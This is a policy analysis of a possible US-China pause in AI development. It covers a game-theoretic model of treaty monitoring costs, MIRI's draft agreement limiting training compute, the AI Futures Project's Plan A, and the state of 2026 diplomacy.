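Each country therefore gains 1.5 from a joint pause. In the example, 0.9 of this comes from a lower chance of catastrophe (10% instead of 40%) and 0.6 from money saved on development. A country that cheats successfully gains another 0.7. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its programme and both race, so the cheating country loses the 1.5 it gained from the pause. With these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%.

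Each country has to pay for monitoring, and neither will accept an agreement if its share of the cost is more than the 1.5 it gains. A workable agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, at a price both countries will pay.

Inspectors' work gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips doubles every six months even while both obey the pause. The gap in capability between them doesn't change, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster. The leading country then has less time to respond, so inspectors have to find the programme sooner after it starts.

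| Months into the pause | Time the follower would need to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would think the agreement was worth the cost. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the three-year pause ended. If it cost twice as much, the countries wouldn't agree to a pause at all. Cooperation would also end sooner if countries reacted slowly. It would end at month 14.8 if a country needed one month to restart after discovering cheating,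 and at month 10.9 if it needed two.

A long joint pause would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe if it held. In Gan's scenario, where racing brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, a two-year joint pause lowers it to 7% and a three-year pause to 2.3%. But if both programmes run to completion after a two-year pause, the chance is still 79%. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research could reduce the danger further and would make the agreement more valuable to keep. Gan estimates that cooperation would then last until month 25.5.

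### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a suitable basis for planning a treaty. The date also assumes the same weak follower as the model of a unilateral pause. Cooperation ends at month 8 if the follower does research at 27% of the leader's speed, and at month 2.5 if it does so at 42%. At 38%, the rough figure for China, it would end after about four months. If monitoring cost half as much, the same figures imply that cooperation would last a year and a half to two years. Cheaper monitoring would therefore matter even more for the United States and China than for the two countries in Gan's main example.

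A 32% chance of detection is also less than most governments would accept. Cheating would be a bad bet on average, but a country that tried it would succeed about two times in three. An American president would have trouble defending such a treaty in the Senate. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. Each country would spend about 5.2 on it, far more than it gains from the agreement. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk that inspectors learn military or commercial secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this risk is a main reason rivals so rarely agree to arms control.

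In this model, very frightened governments can have more trouble keeping an agreement than moderately frightened ones. The leader deters cheating by threatening to restart its research, but if it saw an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, it would rather keep waiting, and the follower would know that. In Gan's version with that level of danger, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately. The problem is probably less severe in practice, because a leader could respond to cheating with sanctions or cyberattacks without resuming dangerous research.

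Some of the model's other assumptions are pessimistic. It counts a follower that overtakes the paused leader as the winner, though in the simulation the leader still finishes first. It also assumes that the agreement can't affect growth in chips. If the two countries also limited the production of new chips, the time to respond would shrink more slowly, and if their stocks of chips stopped growing, it wouldn't shrink at all. But racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible, so good terms wouldn't guarantee that governments kept to them.

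### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an example of such terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. MIRI argues that a pause by only one or two countries would be too weak. It estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. It also expects verification to become harder as chips spread and methods improve.

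The draft limits training by counting FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban is stricter than a freeze at the present frontier. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using R1. MIRI's team set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

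Low limits on training compute make inspection harder because a forbidden run needs fewer chips. At typical efficiency, about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China. Even if inspectors found 99% of them, the rest would be enough for six forbidden runs at once. But a single run of that size would be very unlikely to produce superintelligence, so a low limit also gives inspectors time to notice a larger project.

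Governments would find the chips using company records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. They would move existing chips into monitored buildings, track new ones from the factory, and check whether owners were running old models or training new ones. This approach is plausible for large clusters, because few companies make the chips and training a frontier model takes thousands of them.

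The draft would also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Without this rule, better methods would gradually make any fixed limit on computation ineffective. But it is the hardest rule to enforce, since researchers can share a useful idea about training by email. To enforce it, the draft relies on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers, who would take a large risk in China.

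The United States and China could admit other countries to the agreement's council as needed. MIRI's team expects most countries to join once these two have, partly for the security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses. Countries that refused would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and members could disrupt any project heading for superintelligence. ControlAI's proposed treaty among middle powers relies on similar pressure, but here the pressure would come from the two states best able to apply it.

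The draft lists its own drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, leaked secrets and the end of the American lead, and states that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### Plan A

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the pause would come much later. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each declares its computing power and makes its research transparent. Inspectors count chips, and developers may train models only in data centres that inspectors have audited.

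MIRI's draft would stop development before AI could automate AI research. Plan A would let people use expert-level AI for medicine, science and probably alignment work. That is an advantage only if people can control AI that capable, because otherwise a pause in 2035 comes too late. If people can control it, halting at today's level could give up years of benefits and some of the best help available with the safety problem.

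The timetable leaves six years between the agreement and the pause, long enough to try out inspections before much depended on them. But the pause would last five years, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. To keep it going, the two countries would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips, probably both. Plan A also assumes that an agreement in 2029 would be soon enough.

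### What one country could build first

Many of the measures in both plans would be useful to a single country, which could adopt them without pausing AI development. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so an American register of large chip clusters would be a good start on a world register. Congress could require developers to keep records of large training runs in a form they couldn't later alter. It could also protect whistleblowers, an idea that already has wide support. The government could train inspectors in American data centres, where mistakes would cause less trouble than in Chinese ones.

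Congress could also pass a limit on AI training that would take effect only if China adopted an equivalent one. The law would have to define "equivalent" and name who decides whether China's limit qualifies. Otherwise, a president who disliked the limit could always judge China's version inadequate. Such a law would give Beijing a commitment it could count on instead of just an offer, and it would not reduce the American lead while China refused.

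These preparations could also make a later agreement last longer. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months, and each month saved in responding to a violation adds about four. But spies and saboteurs could use a register to choose which data centres to target, so officials would have to guard it carefully. China might also see American inspections of American companies as ordinary regulation and draw no conclusion from them about a pause.

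A leading state that banned training and limited research on its own would start losing its lead. Sanctions on countries outside an agreement would be hard to justify before there was one to join.

### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about a pause. At talks in Manhattan in September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents, but the talks left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and the White House then said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz,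 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Whether that exchange took place depends on whether the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen counts. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. The alert system wasn't working yet either. In mid-November, the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cited Reuters.

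The Shenzhen meeting produced two spoken commitments. Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

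The American government says it wants warnings of incidents, shared methods for testing models before release, and human control of AI. It also wants to stay ahead, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", yet he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He may mean that he would accept rules negotiated with Xi but not rules from an international body. If so, MIRI's two-member council would suit him better than a United Nations agency, although he has shown no interest in stopping development.

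Xi said China and the United States should keep AI under human control at all times. In VOA's paraphrase, China's foreign ministry wants AI to benefit everyone and opposes "closed, exclusive groupings". China also wants fewer restrictions on chips. An American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely, partly because Chinese officials saw the Trump administration as divided and didn't know whom to talk to.

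Leaving chips out of the September talks probably made the talks easier to hold. But both MIRI's draft and Plan A depend on counting chips, and China has little reason to reveal how many it has while the United States is trying to reduce that number. The United States might offer China some access to chips in exchange for inspections of where they go. Bessent's testing exchanges would be a much easier first step, and could give scientists on both sides evidence they trust about the danger.

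The opportunity may not last. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but their tariff truce expires on 10 January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects the relationship to become more competitive once the new Congress sits. A working alert channel would be useful even then, because a government planning a fixed-term pause could use it to tell its rival privately before the pause begins.

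### Hosts, inspectors and early members

A state that isn't leading in AI could help most by making inspections cheaper and easier to accept. It could develop the inspection equipment. It could also supply the inspectors, since neither leading state would want the other's officials inside its data centres. Both leading states would still worry that the inspectors were spies or had taken bribes, but they would worry less if both had helped design the equipment.

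Some obvious candidates have already partly sided with America. In November Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which includes joint work against smuggling and theft. That cooperation could also help track chips under an agreement, but China objects to this kind of grouping. It might find Switzerland or Brazil, which are not among the nine, easier to accept.

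A joint pause would have to include countries that host data centres, because otherwise companies could move forbidden training there. Several of these countries have a reason to start inspections now, because the new American rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Malaysia, for example, could offer to let inspectors verify who uses its chips in return for easier licences. Its motive would be trade rather than safety, but inspectors would gain experience useful for a later agreement. Trump has said he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, inspectors would have fewer new sites to visit, and host countries would have less to bargain with.

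Other states could pass the agreement's limits into law before the United States and China joined, with a clause delaying the limits until both leaders did the same. Canada would give up little by doing this and would put little pressure on the leaders, but it would give the treaty a tested legal text and some trained staff. Early members would have little say in running MIRI's version of the agreement, which keeps the council small so that it can act quickly. The draft does expect to add states with particular power over AI development to the council, so the Netherlands would have a better claim to a seat than Canada and could make that seat a condition of joining early.
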